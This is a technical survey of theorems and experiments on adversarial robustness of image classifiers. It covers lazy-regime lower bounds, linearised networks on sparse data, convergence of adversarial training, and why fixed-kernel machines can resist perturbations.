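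Bereska and colleagues suggest training a joint autoencoder on the clean-trained and adversarially trained networks to see whether features gain defensive variants or are replaced by new ones. A crosscoder, which is one such autoencoder, describes the activations of both networks with one sparse list of features and gives each feature a separate output vector for each network. If a feature's vector is close to zero in the robust network, that network has probably dropped the feature. If the vector is about equally long in both networks, the robust network has kept the feature, and researchers can check whether its overlaps with other features have changed.

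According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), crosscoders may miss features that exist in only one network because their training objective favours shared features. They can also make shared features look specific to one network when trained with an $\ell_1$ penalty, a common way to enforce sparsity. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns of this problem and avoids the penalty by limiting the number of active features directly. A test of purification would also need to train the crosscoder on attacked images. Dense mixtures barely affect activations on clean images, so a crosscoder trained only on clean images could miss these mixtures.

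### Different data, different outcomes

Cleaning and dropping features are compatible results because the two theories assume different feature strengths. In the sparse coding model, the attack radius is slightly smaller than the strength of the weakest active direction. An attack can weaken a feature but not erase it, so there is no need to drop any. In the patch model, an attack can erase every non-robust feature from the input, and cleaner weights can't recover the lost information.

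In the patch model, adversarial training has hardly any dense mixtures to clean. Such mixtures arise when updates add entire inputs to a neuron's weights, but here an update adds only the patches on which the neuron fires, and each of those patches contains a single feature. Photographs probably have both properties, with several features in the same place and some features too weak to survive an attack.

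One could combine the models by letting some directions in the sparse coding model be weaker than the attack radius. No theorem here covers that case, but the arguments above suggest that adversarial training would clean the strong features and drop the weak ones. A larger radius would make more features weak, so clean accuracy should fall as the radius grows. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, ResNet-34 lost more clean accuracy at the larger of the two $\ell_\infty$ radii. This fits that prediction, but stronger attacks also make the training task harder in other ways.

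## Can a network that stays close to its random start be robust?

Two theorems imply that a network that stays close to its random start cannot be robust, at least when inputs have a very large number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues prove that if every neuron stays within a small distance of its random start, the network remains as fragile as it began. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a linearised network is too simple a function to be robust on sparse data, however far its coefficients move. A network can avoid one of these limitations and still have the other. In experiments on handwritten digits, the networks that became robust had moved only a little further than those that did not.

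### Every network in a small ball

Theorists favour the lazy regime because they can prove that training there reaches low error on new data, although it has a poor reputation in practice, as *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) notes. Wang and colleagues ask whether such networks also withstand attacks. Their network and the condition for staying close to the start are

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}a_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_s,x\rangle),\qquad \|w_s-w_s^{0}\|_2\le\frac{C_0}{\sqrt m}\ \text{ for every } s.$$

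Inputs have length 1, each output weight $a_s$ is a fixed random sign, and the starting weights $w_s^0$ have independent standard Gaussian entries. The lazy ball is the set of networks that satisfy the inequality.

Theorem 3.1 takes any input $x$ chosen before the random weights. With probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the random start, every network in the ball satisfies

$$\mathrm{sign}\,f(x+\delta)\ne\mathrm{sign}\,f(x)\qquad\text{for}\qquad \delta=\eta\,\nabla_xf(x),\quad \|\delta\|_2=O\Big(\frac1{\sqrt d}\Big).$$

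So a single gradient step of this length is enough to change the answer. The width $m$ must lie between $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$, up to constants.

Once the random start is fixed, no choice of weights in the ball makes the network robust at $x$. The theorem therefore covers weights found by clean training, adversarial training or even an exhaustive search by someone who knows both $x$ and the attack. It applies to training inputs as well as new ones, since neither depends on the random weights. It also applies to some networks outside the ball, because multiplying all the hidden weights by the same positive number never changes the sign of the output. If such a rescaling would bring a network into the ball, that network is just as fragile.

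Corollary 3.2 turns this into a bound on robust error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy. If the network gives both answers within the radius around an input, one of them is wrong whatever the label. Averaging over the data and applying Markov's inequality shows that, with probability at least $1-10\gamma$ over the random start, every network in the ball has a robust error of at least 0.9. With $\gamma=0.01$, this holds for at least 90% of random starts.

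This argument does not depend on the labels. The bound would hold even if every input had the label $+1$, so no network in the ball can robustly give the same answer to every input. This failure comes from the random function that the network computes before training, which a lazy network cannot remove, rather than from a difficult task or a lack of good features.

### Why one gradient step is enough

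If the output is nearly linear around $x$, changing its sign takes a perturbation of length about $|f(x)|/\|\nabla_xf(x)\|_2$. The proof shows that the output is small, the gradient is large, and the function is close to linear over this short distance.

At the random start, $f(x)$ is a sum of $m$ terms with random signs, each of order $1/\sqrt m$, which mostly cancel to leave a total of around 0.7. Since the input has length 1, training can change each neuron's inner product by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$. The factor in front of the sum reduces this to $C_0/m$, so the $m$ neurons together can shift the output by at most $C_0$. This limit determines the size of the ball, and according to Wang and colleagues, $C_0/\sqrt m$ is the largest radius their analysis allows.

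The gradient is much larger. It equals

$$\nabla_xf(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{s:\,\langle w_s,x\rangle>0}a_s\,w_s .$$

About half of the neurons are active, and each contributes a random vector of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$ to the gradient. The sum of $m/2$ such vectors has length about $\sqrt{d/2}$, which is about 20 for an image of 784 pixels. Training can move the active weight vectors, but this changes the gradient by at most $C_0$. Training can also switch neurons on or off, but only those whose initial inner product with $x$ was within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of zero. With a million neurons and $C_0=1$, fewer than a thousand can switch, and if their vectors point in random directions, they change the gradient by only about 3% of $\sqrt d$. For large enough $d$ and $m$, the gradient therefore still has length at least $\sqrt d/4$.

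The last step bounds how much the gradient changes along the way. A perturbation of length $1/\sqrt d$ typically changes a neuron's inner product by about $1/\sqrt d$, so it switches roughly one neuron in $\sqrt d$. Ignoring constants, the weight vectors of those neurons add up to

$$\frac1{\sqrt m}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt d}}\cdot\sqrt d=d^{1/4}.$$

This is 5 compared with $\sqrt d=28$ for 784 pixels, and 32 compared with 1,000 for a million dimensions. So the function becomes closer to linear, relative to its slope, as the dimension grows.

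That calculation is for a perturbation chosen in advance, but the actual attack follows the gradient and so depends on the weights. The proof must therefore bound the change for all short perturbations and all networks in the ball at once. It does this by covering the set of perturbations with a fine grid, bounding the change at each grid point, and then bounding how much the change can vary between grid points. Most of the theorem's restrictions on width come from this step.

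The argument builds on a theorem about untrained networks by Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. They point out that for ReLU networks, the attacker could move along $\sum_s a_sw_s$, which is the same for every input, instead of the gradient. This works because about half of the sum's terms belong to neurons that are active at any given $x$, so the sum has a cosine of about 0.7 with the gradient at every input.

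The sparse coding network also has one fragile direction for all inputs, the average label direction $Mw^*$, but this direction depends only on the data, whereas $\sum_s a_sw_s$ depends on the random weights. If two networks stayed close to independent random starts, their fragile directions would be almost perpendicular, and an attack that exploited only the random gradient of one would rarely fool the other. Real attacks often transfer between networks with independent starts, so randomness left over from initialization is unlikely to be the main cause of adversarial examples in practice.

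### The required width and dimension

The lower limit on the width grows as a power of $d$, while the upper limit grows almost exponentially. For large $d$ this leaves plenty of room, but at ordinary sizes the lower limit is above the upper one. With all constants set to 1, the limits are:

| Input | Dimension, $d$ | Minimum width, $d^{2.4}$ | Maximum width, $\exp(d^{0.24})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 8.8 million | 141 |
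| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 230 million | 960 |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | $2.7\times10^{12}$ | 39 million |
| Colour photograph, 1,000 × 1,000 pixels | 3 million | $3.5\times10^{15}$ | $3.7\times10^{15}$ |

No width satisfies both conditions until $d$ reaches about 2.97 million, where the network needs about $3.4\times10^{15}$ neurons and $10^{22}$ hidden weights. The constants in the proof are also much larger than 1. When $C_0=1$, one of the error terms is $327\,d^{1/4}$, which is smaller than the gradient's guaranteed length of $\sqrt d/4$ only if $d$ is greater than about 3 trillion.

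The upper limit probably reflects the method of proof rather than a real change in behaviour. Bubeck and colleagues' theorem for random ReLU networks has the same limit, but they say a small modification would raise the exponent from 0.24 to any value below 0.5. At 0.49, the maximum width for MNIST would be about 240 billion, well above the minimum. Their theorem for smooth activation functions is even less restrictive, and with its constants set to 1, it covers random networks with 784 inputs and 100,000 neurons.

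*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on width for random networks, including those with more than two layers. Its proof needs the function to be nearly linear only along the gradient, the one direction the attack uses, rather than in every direction around $x$. Montanari and Wu found the old limit puzzling because it suggested that extremely wide networks might be more robust than narrower ones, even though the two generalise similarly. But their theorem covers only networks before training. Extending it to the lazy ball would require showing that the function stays nearly linear along the attack direction for every choice of weights in the ball.

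### Experiments on zeros and ones

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with 12,665 images for training and 2,115 for testing. They resized the images to between 25 and 784 pixels to vary the dimension.

In the clean training experiments, the networks had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 neurons, and training stopped if any neuron left the ball. The constant $C_0$ ranged from 10 to 40. All the networks had a test error below 1%. The researchers then looked for the shortest step along the gradient that changed each prediction. The length of this step fell roughly as $1/\sqrt d$, while the length of the gradient grew roughly as $\sqrt d$, as the proof predicts. The step was longer for networks with a larger $C_0$.

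Wang and colleagues trained networks adversarially with PGD attacks, moving the weights back into the ball after each update. Every image had length 1. With 1,000 neurons and $C_0=10$, the networks were robust at small attack radii, but robust accuracy collapsed when the radius reached about $5/\sqrt d$, which is 0.18 for full-size digits and 0.5 for 100-pixel images. At slightly larger radii, robust accuracy was zero.

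They also fixed the image size at 784 pixels and the attack radius at 0.2, and varied the width and how far neurons could move. Robust accuracy was zero when neurons had to stay well within about $25/\sqrt m$ of their start. When neurons could move slightly further, adversarial training produced networks that withstood all the PGD attacks. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime.

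None of the networks in the clean training experiments met both of the theorem's width conditions. For full-size digits, even 100,000 neurons is far below the minimum of 8.8 million, and at every image size, even 1,000 neurons is above the maximum. The 1,000-neuron networks in the adversarial training experiment met neither condition at any image size. The results therefore don't test the theorem as stated, but they suggest that the mechanism in its proof also operates at widths the theorem doesn't cover.

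The dependence on dimension is the best evidence for this. A 0 and a 1 should look about equally different at most of these resolutions, so the task itself should not make the tolerable radius shrink as $1/\sqrt d$. The numbers also fit the proof. If the gradient keeps its initial length of about $\sqrt{d/2}$, an attack of length $5/\sqrt d$ shifts the output by about 3.5 at every resolution. This is a plausible size for the network's output, since its neurons can shift that output by at most 10.

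The threshold of $25/\sqrt m$ is harder to interpret. The theorem treats $C_0$ as a constant that becomes negligible next to $\sqrt d$, but here $\sqrt d$ is only 28. A rough calculation suggests what happens at this distance. To cancel the random gradient at one input completely, each active neuron would have to move by

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt m}\,\|\nabla_xf(x)\|_2\;\approx\;\frac{\sqrt{2d}}{\sqrt m}\;\approx\;\frac{40}{\sqrt m}.$$

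The observed threshold is of the same order, so the networks may have become robust once they could undo much of their random start. If so, the threshold of 25 should grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$. Wang and colleagues varied the width in this experiment but not the dimension, so their data can't confirm this.

A network can move this far without learning new features in Allen-Zhu and Li's sense. With 1,000 neurons, the threshold distance is 0.79, while the initial weight vectors have length 28, so the cosine between a neuron's initial and final weights is still above 0.999. In their account of feature learning, that cosine might be as low as 0.2.

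The neurons' responses can change much more than their directions. A random weight vector has an inner product of only about 1 with an image of length 1, so a shift of 0.79 could switch more than half of the neurons on or off. A robust network with 1,000 neurons may therefore no longer behave like its linearisation. With a million neurons, the threshold would be 0.025, and at most about 2% of the neurons could switch at a given image. If the same rule holds at that width, some robust networks stay close to their random start by both measures. The digit experiments therefore support the claim that a network must leave a ball of a certain size, but not the claim that it must learn new features.

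### Starting without a random gradient

The theorem also depends on how the network starts. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies a network that is the difference between two subnetworks with the same starting weights, a "mirror initialization". The network's initial output is zero everywhere, so its gradient with respect to the input is also zero. Wang and colleagues' proof then fails at its second step, because the attack has no random gradient to follow. Hou and colleagues prove that, in regression with a fixed number of dimensions, such networks can be as robust as any estimator if training stops early.

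In 2019, Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training of very wide networks reaches nearly the lowest robust training error available close to the random start. They assumed that a robust classifier exists there. Wang and colleagues reply that this assumption may be false, because their own theorem rules out any robust classifier in the lazy ball around the random start. They call the differences between the two settings, including tied output weights, potentially unimportant. But if tying the weights makes neurons start in pairs that cancel, that difference is crucial, because it removes the source of fragility that Wang and colleagues' proof relies on.

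### Linearised networks on sparse data

Allen-Zhu and Li's lower bound has nothing to do with a leftover random function. They consider the functions that a linearised version of their symmetric network can represent. Without the smoothing noise, these are

$$p(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\langle v_i,x\rangle\Big(\mathbf 1[\langle w_i,x\rangle\ge b_i]-\mathbf 1[-\langle w_i,x\rangle\ge b_i]\Big).$$

The random vectors $w_i$ are fixed, but the coefficients $v_i$ can be any vectors and are not confined to a ball. With all $v_i=0$, the model gives the same answer to every input and is right half the time on balanced data, with or without an attack. The question is whether any choice of coefficients does better under attack.

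The theorem uses the simplest form of the sparse coding model, in which each dictionary direction is a single coordinate and there is no noise. A linear classifier with weights $w^*$ then labels every clean input correctly. Theorem G.1 in the appendix says that for any model with at most $d^C$ neurons, there is a constant $c_6>0$ such that, at the $\ell_\infty$ radius $\tau=d^{-c_6}$,

$$\Pr\big[\exists\,\delta,\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\tau:\ \mathrm{sign}(p(x+\delta))\ne y\big]\;\ge\;\frac{1-o(1)}{2}.$$

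With high probability over the $w_i$, this holds for every choice of coefficients. The number of active directions $k$ can range from $d^{c_6/100}$ to $d^{0.5-c_6/100}$.

Theorem 5.6 in the main text gives the condition as $k=1/d^c$, which must be a misprint, almost certainly for $k=d^c$, because $k$ would otherwise be less than 1. With this correction and $c=c_6/100$, the stated radius of $1/k^{100}$ equals $d^{-c_6}$, the lower end of the range in the appendix. Corollary 5.7 extends the bound to all polynomials of constant degree, since a linearised network of polynomial size can represent them.

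### Why weak signals add up

A robust model of this data must not respond to directions that are barely present in the input. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can add a small amount $\tau$ to every coordinate, most of which were zero. A linear classifier responds to each of these changes, and together they shift its output by about $d\tau$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With a million dimensions, a radius of around 0.000001 is enough to change the prediction. In a network that has learned the dictionary directions, the thresholds block these small changes.

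A polynomial could approximate this by cubing each coordinate. A change of 0.001 then contributes only a billionth, and a million such changes shift the output by 0.001. But cubing also distorts how much each entry of the clean input counts. In the earlier example with 145 active directions, active entries range from 0.083 to 1. Under the true labelling rule, with equal weights, an entry of 1 counts as much as 12 of the smallest entries. After cubing, it counts as much as 1,700 of them, so the model often gets the label wrong even without an attack.

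The task requires a function that is close to zero for small entries and close to linear for larger ones. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a low-degree polynomial cannot bend sharply enough to do both. If it is nearly linear on the larger entries, it must be nearly linear everywhere, so it fails to filter out the weak signals.

The neurons in a linearised network have sharp thresholds, but these are not aligned with individual coordinates. A random $w_i$ overlaps about equally with every coordinate, so whether the neuron is active is almost unrelated to whether any particular coordinate is. To suppress coordinate $j$ when it is weak, the network needs a neuron whose weights point mainly along $j$. It can get one through feature learning, but not by adjusting coefficients over random neurons.

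### From random neurons to one bad perturbation

The proof reduces the linearised network to a polynomial. It adds a little random noise to the input, which counts toward the attack radius and smooths the thresholds. Each neuron then becomes a power series in $\langle w_i,x\rangle/(\tau\|w_i\|_2)$. For a clean input, the inner product is about 1 and $\|w_i\|_2$ is about $\sqrt d$, so this ratio is tiny and its high powers are negligible. If the network has at most $d^C$ neurons, terms of degree above about $10{,}000(C+1)$ cannot affect the answer.

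The next step of the proof uses a perturbation $\delta$ that makes one of the remaining terms as large as possible, and $\sqrt d$ inputs that have no active coordinates in common. Adding one of these inputs to $\delta$ usually changes the polynomial only slightly. Otherwise, an attacker could combine small amounts of them into a perturbation with a larger effect than $\delta$, which is impossible because $\delta$ was chosen to have the largest effect.

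For most inputs $z$, the model therefore gives the same answer to $\delta+z$ and $\delta-z$, possibly after rescaling $\delta$ slightly. But $z$ and $-z$ have opposite labels and are equally likely, so one of the two answers is wrong, which produces the error of one half. The same perturbation works on nearly the whole dataset.

A mirrored start would not help here, because the model already has no random function to cancel. A larger ball would not help either, because the $v_i$ are already unrestricted. The network could fall outside the theorem only if the $w_i$ changed or there were many more of them.

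### How far the lower bound reaches

Allen-Zhu and Li contrast this failure with their adversarially trained network, which withstands $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of radius about $1/k^{1.75}$. When $k=d^{c_6/100}$, that radius is far larger than the $d^{-c_6}$ at which every linearised model fails, so feature learning provably helps. But the network's radius shrinks as $k$ grows and falls below $d^{-c_6}$ once $k$ exceeds about $d^{0.57c_6}$. Beyond that point, linearised models still provably fail, but the proof covers only radii at which the trained network might fail too.

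The constant $c_6$ is also very small. The proof requires $\tau^{100{,}000(C+1)}\ge1/d$, so $c_6$ is at most $1/(100{,}000(C+1))$, which is less than 1/200,000 because $C$ is greater than 1. With a million dimensions, the radius $d^{-c_6}$ is then above 0.9999. An attacker with that radius can erase almost any active entry, so no classifier could be robust. For the proven gap to apply with even two active directions, $d$ would have to exceed $10^{100{,}000}$.

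For linear classifiers, the gap doesn't depend on such extreme numbers. With a million dimensions and 145 active directions, they fail at a radius of about 0.000001, while the adversarially trained network should withstand about 0.00017, if all constants are 1. Linearised networks of moderate size plausibly fail somewhere in between, since they can't isolate single directions either, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

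The bound allows at most $d^C$ neurons, so it also does not cover infinitely wide networks. Both lower bounds cover only neurons whose directions are random or nearly random, so neither applies to a linear model or kernel machine built on features that a network has already learned.

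## Do robust kernel machines contradict these impossibility results?

Robust kernel machines do not contradict either lower bound, but they are evidence against the broader idea that a model must learn features to become robust. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, found that kernel machines with fixed features withstood attacks better than clean-trained networks on several small image datasets. Three groups of theorists have also proved that adversarial training can work in networks that stay near their random initial weights. Their results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' lower bound mainly because the random initial function, which makes such lazy networks fragile, is either absent in these theorems or small compared with what the network learns.

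### Training as a game against the attacker

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, treat adversarial training as a repeated game. In each round, the attacker perturbs the training inputs and the network takes one gradient step on the resulting loss. If these losses were convex in the weights, a standard result from online learning would imply that the average loss over all rounds stays close to that of the best fixed weights. A wide network is almost linear in its weights near its random start, so the result nearly holds even though the real losses are not convex. The argument works for any attack algorithm, even one whose perturbations jump abruptly as the weights change.

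The resulting guarantee is

$$\min_{t\le T} L_{\mathcal A}(W_t)\;\le\;\min_{W\in B(R)}L_*(W)+\varepsilon .$$

Here $L_{\mathcal A}$ is the training loss under the attack used during training, $L_*$ is the training loss under the strongest possible attack, $B(R)$ contains all networks whose weights are within distance $R$ of the initial weights, and $\varepsilon$ is a small error, not an attack radius. Gao and colleagues prove this for deep ReLU networks if each training step ends by moving the weights back into $B(R)$. Two-layer networks with a smooth activation function don't need this step. Their width must be of order $R^4/\varepsilon^2$, which is a million neurons if $R=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the constant is 1.

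If every network in the ball is fragile, the right-hand side is large and the guarantee is useless. Gao and colleagues therefore assume that, for any $\varepsilon$, the NTK's function space contains a function that is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct label at every allowed perturbation of every training input. This is plausible for a kernel that can approximate any continuous function. Under this assumption, a wide enough two-layer network has robust weights within some distance $R$ of its initial weights. This distance depends on the data, the attack and $\varepsilon$, but not on the width. Because $R$ can be exponentially large in the input dimension, Gao and colleagues treat this part of the result as only "qualitative guidance".

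Wang and colleagues dispute this assumption based on their lower bound. They add that coming close to the best network in the ball means little if that network is also fragile, and that Gao and colleagues bound only the training error. This last point does not resolve the conflict, because the lower bound applies to training inputs as well as new ones.

What resolves it, for two-layer networks, is how the network starts. Gao and colleagues give every neuron a twin with the same random weights and the opposite output sign, so the initial network is

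$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m/2}a_r\big[\sigma(\langle w_r,x\rangle)-\sigma(\langle \bar w_r,x\rangle)\big]=0,\qquad \bar w_r=w_r .$$

They describe the twin neurons as a way to avoid a technical nuisance, but the twins also remove the random input gradient, as does the mirror initialization that Hou and colleagues use. Without twins, that gradient has a length of about 20 for an image of 784 pixels. Suppose a ReLU network with twins has $m$ = 1,000,000 neurons, and training moves each one by at most $1/\sqrt m$. The random parts then cancel except where one twin is on and the other is off, which leaves a gradient of length roughly 0.8. The learned changes add at most 1 to that length. A perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt d$ is no longer guaranteed to change the network's answer.

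The permitted movement also differs, because $C_0$ in the lower bound stays fixed as the dimension $d$ grows, whereas $R$ may grow with $d$. By the earlier rough calculation, cancelling the random gradient at one input takes a total movement of about $\sqrt d$, or 28 for 784 pixels. A large enough $R$ would allow this cancellation even without twins.

The theorem for deep networks uses ordinary random initialization, but it guarantees only a loss close to the lowest achieved by any network in the ball. It would therefore hold even if all of those networks were fragile.

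### Robust training with polynomial width

*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) removes both the exponential width and the assumption about the kernel. It considers a two-layer ReLU network and $n$ training inputs of length 1, any two of which are at least $\delta$ apart. An $\ell_2$ attacker can move each input by at most $\rho$. A width polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$, where $\gamma=\delta(\delta-2\rho)$, is then enough for adversarial training to reach, with high probability, a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on the attacked training inputs.

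To show that a robust network exists near the random start, they construct the function

$$f^*(x)=y_1\,q(\langle x_1,x\rangle)+\dots+y_n\,q(\langle x_n,x\rangle).$$

Here $q$ is a low-degree polynomial, and $q(\langle x_i,x\rangle)$ is close to 1 when $x$ is near $x_i$ and close to 0 when $x$ is near any other training input. The function has the form of a kernel machine because it adds up similarities to the training points. The polynomial has to rise from 0 to 1 over an interval of length $\gamma/2$. With $\rho=0.05$ and random inputs about 1.22 apart, the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.999, which is easy. If two inputs are only 0.3 apart, it runs from 0.969 to 0.999, and the exponent $1/\gamma$ rises from 0.7 to 17.

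Such a function memorises the training set. If a new input is far from every training point, the function's output is close to zero, so its sign carries little information. The theorem therefore covers only training loss.

This network also differs from the one in the lower bound. If we rescale its hidden weights to be standard Gaussian, it becomes

$$f(x)=m^{-1/3}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^m a_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_s,x\rangle+b_s),\qquad a_s=\pm1 .$$

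The factor $m^{-1/3}$ doesn't affect the sign of the output, but it means that the learned part of the sum must grow to about $m^{1/3}$ to produce outputs of order 1, while the random part stays at about 1. Each neuron may move by $R/m^{1/6}$ instead of $C_0/\sqrt m$. With a million neurons and both constants equal to 1, that is 0.1 instead of 0.001. For 784 pixels, a weight vector has length 28, so its direction still barely changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide networks stay close to their linearised versions. These networks are lazy in that sense, but they can leave the small ball that the lower bound covers.

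The rescaling also suggests why a polynomial width can be enough. The initial input gradient now has a length of about $m^{-1/3}\sqrt{d/2}$, which falls below 1 once the network has more than $(d/2)^{1.5}$ neurons, or about 7,800 for 784 pixels.

### Near-optimal test error

A low training loss leaves open whether the network is robust on new data. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, prove that it can be. They train the hidden layer of a two-layer ReLU network on the logistic loss, with the output scaled by $\rho/\sqrt m$. Here $\rho$ is a scaling factor, not the attack radius, which they call $\tau$. The data can follow any distribution on the unit ball, even with noisy labels. For any $\varepsilon$, suitable settings give

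$$\mathcal R_A(W)\;\le\;\inf_g\mathcal R_A(g)+O(\varepsilon),$$

where $\mathcal R_A$ is the expected logistic loss under the strongest attack and $g$ ranges over all measurable functions, not only neural networks.

The theorem assumes that the training attack always finds the worst perturbation, which no known efficient algorithm guarantees. It also requires early stopping at a distance set by the complexity of a good robust solution, which Li and Telgarsky assume is known. They suggest that a validation set could replace that knowledge in practice. The amount of data must also grow faster than the width, because attacks add a term of order $\sqrt{\tau m/n}$ to the bound on test error. One suitable choice is $\rho=n^{-1/6}$ and $m=\sqrt n$, which gives $\rho=0.1$ and only 1,000 neurons for a million training examples.

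A function with near-optimal loss can still have low robust accuracy. If an attacker can make the classes look identical, no function does better than guessing. A small excess loss can also come with a larger excess error. Li and Telgarsky give an example in which the best possible robust error is one half, yet a function with almost optimal loss is wrong on every attacked input. Choosing the best decision threshold after training prevents this second failure. Their bound for the logistic loss then implies that a function with an excess loss of 0.01 has a robust error at most about 12 percentage points above the best possible.

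Li and Telgarsky compare their theorem with the two earlier convergence results, but they do not discuss the lower bound of Wang and colleagues. The scalings again suggest why both results can hold. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so does $\rho$, which makes the random initial function smaller. The weights may move a total distance of about $R_\varepsilon/\rho$, where $R_\varepsilon$ measures the complexity of the target function. This distance eventually exceeds any fixed $C_0$.

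In the following table, all distances refer to networks with standard Gaussian starting weights. The constants called $R$ differ between theorems.

| Theorem | Random initial function | Total distance weights may move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Full size | At most $C_0$ | Every network in the ball is fragile |
| Gao and colleagues, two layers | Zero | $R$, independent of width | Low robust training loss, if the kernel allows it |
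| Zhang and colleagues | Shrinks as $m^{-1/3}$ | $R\,m^{1/3}$ | Low robust training loss |
| Li and Telgarsky | Shrinks with $\rho$ | $R_\varepsilon/\rho$ | Near-optimal robust test loss |

The order of the limits also differs. Li and Telgarsky fix the dimension and let the amount of data grow, with $R_\varepsilon$ as large as the task requires. In Allen-Zhu and Li's lower bound for linearised networks, the dimension grows and the number of neurons is at most polynomial in it. On their sparse data, a near-initialisation network could presumably become robust, but only with more neurons than their theorem covers.

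### Kernel machines on small images

The experiments by Yadav and colleagues concern models with no random start at all. A kernel machine predicts with

$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i K(x,x_i),$$

where $K$ is typically the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ or the Laplacian kernel $\exp(-\|x-x_i\|/\sigma)$. The length scale $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. They fitted the coefficients in three ways: ridge regression, which uses the squared loss, a support vector machine (SVM), which uses the hinge loss, and logistic regression. The comparison networks were fully connected networks and LeNet, a small convolutional network.

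The main datasets were FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). For each type of model, the researchers tuned the settings for clean accuracy, not robustness. They then attacked each model with 100-step PGD and an adaptive version of PGD, and reported the lower of the two accuracies.

Kernel machines generally lost accuracy more slowly than clean-trained networks as the attack radius grew. In one two-class FashionMNIST task at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 20/255, Gaussian kernel logistic regression was 70 percentage points more accurate than the fully connected network. WideResNet-28-10 had higher clean accuracy than LeNet but lost robust accuracy faster, so using a larger network did not close the gap.

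The most striking result is for KMNIST at a radius of 40/255, where some kernel machines even faced adversarially trained networks:

| Model | Training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel logistic regression | clean | 73.4% |
| LeNet | adversarial | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network | adversarial | 20.1% |
| Gaussian kernel SVM | clean | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel ridge regression | clean | 12.5% |

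KMNIST has ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The Gaussian kernel appears at both the top and the bottom of the table, so a fixed kernel alone can't explain the 73.4%. The loss, the length scale or the amount of training must matter a great deal.

The comparison also favours the kernel machine, because the networks had trained against perturbations of at most 16/255 and the test radius was two and a half times as large. Adversarial training does not optimise a network to withstand attacks beyond its training radius. Kernel logistic regression also had lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models.

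Yadav and colleagues also ran a test that depends less on a single radius. For several hundred images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each model. On KMNIST, the median image needed nearly twice as large a perturbation to fool kernel logistic regression as to fool the adversarially trained networks. The kernel machine was also more robust on the median FashionMNIST image. But the sample included only images that all the models classified correctly, so the test did not count the kernel machine's extra errors on clean images.

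The kernel machines' advantage nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10. The experiments used five two-class tasks rather than the full ten-class problem. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks in four of the five, by at most about 4%. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines against $\ell_2$ attacks and more robust against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

Some models seem robust to attacks only because their gradients are misleading, which is called gradient masking. Yadav and colleagues checked for it with a black-box attack that needs no access to the gradient. The attack shifts every pixel slightly up or down at random, compares the resulting loss with the loss after the opposite shifts, and averages many comparisons to estimate a direction. If it succeeds more often than PGD, the PGD result overstates the model's robustness.

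This problem appeared only in the Laplacian random-feature classifiers, whose accuracy was substantially lower under the black-box attack than under PGD. These classifiers approximate a kernel machine with a linear model over many random waves, and for the Laplacian kernel some of those waves have extremely high frequencies. For Gaussian random-feature classifiers, PGD was consistently the stronger attack, so the black-box results don't undermine the 73.4%.

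They don't fully confirm it either. The researchers concede that their attacks had been tuned for neural networks. The black-box attack also relies on differences in the loss, so, like PGD, it could fail where the function is almost flat around an image. A short length scale can produce such flat regions, and Yadav and colleagues found that shorter length scales made kernel machines more robust. An attack that moves an image towards the nearest training image of another class would be a useful further test.

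### Why a fixed kernel can be robust

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, treat a perturbation of the input as a bounded perturbation in the kernel's feature space. For a kernel with $K(x,x)=1$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\;\le\;\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\,\sqrt{2-2K(x,x+\delta)},$$

where $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ is the norm of the function in the kernel's function space. For a Gaussian kernel and a perturbation a tenth as long as $\sigma$, the square root is about 0.1. A function with a small norm therefore changes little, whatever direction the attacker chooses. A lazy network with a full-size random start has no such guarantee, because its random initial function adds a steep slope that the norm of the learned part does not measure.

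This bound does not explain everything that Yadav and colleagues found. For a fixed norm, it is tighter for longer length scales and smoother kernels, whereas they found shorter length scales and less smooth kernels more robust. For the same perturbation, the square root is 0.44 with the Laplacian kernel instead of 0.1. These findings do not contradict the bound, because the norm can change with the kernel. A kernel machine with a short length scale behaves somewhat like a nearest-neighbour classifier, much like the function that Zhang and colleagues construct, so an attacker may have to move an image most of the way towards another class to fool it.

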